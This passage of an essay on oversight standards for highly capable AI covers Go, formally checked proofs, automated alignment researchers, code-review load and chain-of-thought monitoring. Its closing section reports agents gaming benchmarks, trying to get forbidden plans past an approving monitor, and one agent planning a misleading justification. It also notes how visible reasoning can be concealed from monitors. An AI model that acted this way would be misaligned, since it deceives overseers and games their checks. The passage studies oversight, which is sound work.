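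It is less certain that the teaching caused the improvement. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, and players who have seen a dozen surprising solutions may simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed a test of teachability. Some of the concepts that failed may have been already familiar, or useful in only one position, but others may have been ones that people can't learn.

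If the teaching did work, a grandmaster who learned the idea might find the next such move unaided, and the imitation standard would then allow the program to play it. A strict standard can therefore sacrifice less performance over time if the overseer keeps learning from the system's rejected proposals.

### A weaker player's approval

None of these studies measures how much the foresight standard reduces performance. Filan proposed an experiment that would. A program would train much as AlphaGo did, but its reward for each move would be a 5-dan amateur's estimate of the resulting position. A Go program as strong as the amateur could supply the estimates, so nobody would have to rate millions of moves by hand. The trained program would then play the amateur, to measure how much it had gained over its overseer, and an ordinarily trained program, to measure how much strength it had lost.

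Filan suggested this to Lindner in 2025, when it was only an idea. Lindner liked it and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, so a graduate student might be able to do it.

The result would probably depend on how the amateur made his estimates. If he judged each position at a glance, a perfectly trained program would always choose the move that led to the position he liked best. It would play better than he does because it would consider every legal move, but it would share all his misjudgements. Filan therefore suggested letting the amateur look at some possible continuations first. Search raised the rating of AlphaGo Zero's network from 3,055 to 5,185, which gives some idea of how much this could help. But that network had already learned from millions of games, and looking ahead might help a weaker judge much less.

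### Proofs that nobody had found

Formal mathematics has something close to the rules that decide who wins a game, which other research lacks. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems, including new bounds in high-dimensional sphere packing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each result resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. An internal version of Astra, then unreleased, found the arguments. According to OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that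 the Lean files contain no placeholders for missing steps.

So people could check ten results that nobody had reached in at least a decade of trying. A strict imitation standard would have excluded all ten. It is harder to say whether the explanation standard would have excluded them, because it requires an overseer to follow an argument as well as check it, and Lean only checks it. A mathematician can confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, run the checker and be sure that the theorem is true without knowing why. To follow the argument, she would have to read the 249-page manuscript that covers all ten results. OpenAI also published a model's narration of its thinking for each solution, which might help her understand the proof, but the proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether the narration is accurate.

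Mathematicians seem able to follow at least some of the mathematics that AI models produce. In May 2026, OpenAI published a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The company says the disproof has already inspired further results, which would be difficult if nobody understood it.

Without a formal proof, checking depends on a small number of people. In February 2026, OpenAI had an internal model attempt all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians in several specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. The overseer of such a proof might have to be one of the few specialists in its field, and a company that produced hundreds of them would soon run out of specialists to check them.

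Formal checking removes most of the restriction's drawbacks in a field where the overseer can state exactly what she wants to know, but it can't confirm that a drug is safe for a particular patient.

### Methods from automated researchers

AI safety research has no equivalent of Lean, so its checks are less certain. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception, in smaller models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw how the trained model scored on several benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

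A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method scored 50%, because it had closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across benchmarks, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human method on all seven behaviours, and the agents overtook the best human method after 6.4 hours on average.

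The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above average. The improvements were not just noise, though, because the leading method also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

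The agents' main advantage was that they could try many variations of familiar methods and keep the one that worked. They do not seem to have won by having ideas that people could not have had. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach based on published work. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A language model scored the novelty of the winning methods and the human ideas out of 100. The winning methods scored 39 for flattery and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41.

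Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could only pursue proposals the judge considered novel. The winning methods' novelty rose to 64 and 66 points, and they did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery, so keeping to familiar methods would have had mixed effects. This is weak evidence from two cases, but it suggests that developers need not lose much by following the explanation standard in a field where most good methods resemble known ones.

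To make the methods understandable, the study required each agent to write a short paper explaining its method before training. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, rejected the method if the code did something materially different, and the agents could not change the paper after seeing the result. Anyone can therefore read what an agent did and why it expected that to work. But the agents chose between methods by benchmark score, which shows whether a method worked but not whether anyone could have predicted that. An overseer applying the explanation standard would also need to see why the method should make a model more honest in general, rather than only better at honesty tests.

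Many research questions have no benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes tasks that are hard to supervise, and that its results could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. The overseer would believe that she had followed and checked the argument, so the explanation standard would appear to be met.

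The assisted standard relies on helpers that may be less capable than the model they oversee. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a general index. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on tests of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The gap in ability was small, so the result doesn't show how well a much weaker helper would do.

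None of these developers seems to have trained a large system both with and without the restriction, as DeepMind in effect did on a small scale for Go. How much the restriction would limit results in mathematics or safety research can therefore only be inferred from what the systems achieved without it. Most of the figures also come from the companies that built the systems. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve.

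### How much people can review

The explanation and assisted standards both assume that someone has time to review what the model proposes. Software companies are a good place to test this, because engineers already review each other's code before adding it to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 proposed code changes at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed.

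The company reached that target after ten months, when it attributed about 90% of the changes to AI. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level because there were also more developers. The number of code reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
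| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of unreviewed code grew more than these percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also rose. For every 100 changes before the target, there were 310 at the end. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were doing more careful reviewing than before but could not keep up.

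A company that insisted on the old level of human review would have had to accept fewer changes. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each doing as much as before, it could have handled about 1.5 times the earlier volume, or roughly half of what it actually produced. By this rough estimate, the explanation standard could reduce output by about half. The reduction may be larger, because AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes of similar size to get from the first human review to completion.

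An approval without a comment is weak evidence that the reviewer understood the change. She may have read ten simple lines and found nothing to say, or she may have skimmed 300 lines at the end of the day. The study by He and colleagues could not distinguish these cases. If only an AI system reviewed the code, the company could still claim to follow the restriction by treating that system as the overseer. The company would then have to show that the system could understand the change and that its judgement was trustworthy.

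The extra unreviewed code did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss a hidden flaw that causes no trouble for a year, or code that becomes hard to maintain. They also don't show whether someone understood the code before it went into use, which is what the restriction requires. The company is an extreme case because it had an unlimited budget for AI tools, and others may have adopted the tools more slowly and kept more human review.

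### Reading a model's reasoning

When people can't review everything, a developer can have another model read the system's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Chen and colleagues did this with their automated researchers. After each run, a monitor looked for cheating in the full record, including the chain of thought, and Claude Opus 4.8 then examined every suspicious case.

Cheating was confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score through random variation. In 10, it built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitor that approved proposals. Some attempts involved more than one of these methods. One agent wanted to copy the way a flattery test slips a false belief into a question and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if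 it varied the wording.

This agent planned to give its overseer a plausible explanation that left out the real reason. The plan was visible because the agent wrote it where a monitor could read it. In the loan and hiring decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied, the influences on the models were harder to detect because the models rarely mentioned them.

None of the attempts to copy benchmarks or mislead the reviewer produced a method that ranked in the top three. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor noticed, and nobody knows what fraction it caught. Agents cheated in about 3% of attempts if the monitor caught 80% of cases, and in about 12% if it caught 20%. The agents and the final reviewer were also the same model, so they may have failed to recognize some of the same kinds of cheating.

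Penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach the model to conceal it. A developer who wants to keep learning from the chain of thought therefore has a reason to use the monitor to discard the work of agents that cheated, as Chen and colleagues did, rather than to train on the monitor's reports. But discarding the work doesn't remove the tendency to cheat, so the next agent may try the same thing.

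Chen and colleagues do not think their agents were trying hard to avoid detection. They warn that an agent trying harder for a high score could manipulate the evaluation or report only its best runs. As one remedy, they suggest having automated researchers develop training that makes reasoning easier to monitor, using existing benchmarks to measure progress. Those benchmarks would need to be paired with hidden tests, as the tests of flattery and deception were, because a model could learn to write revealing thoughts only in the situations a benchmark covers.
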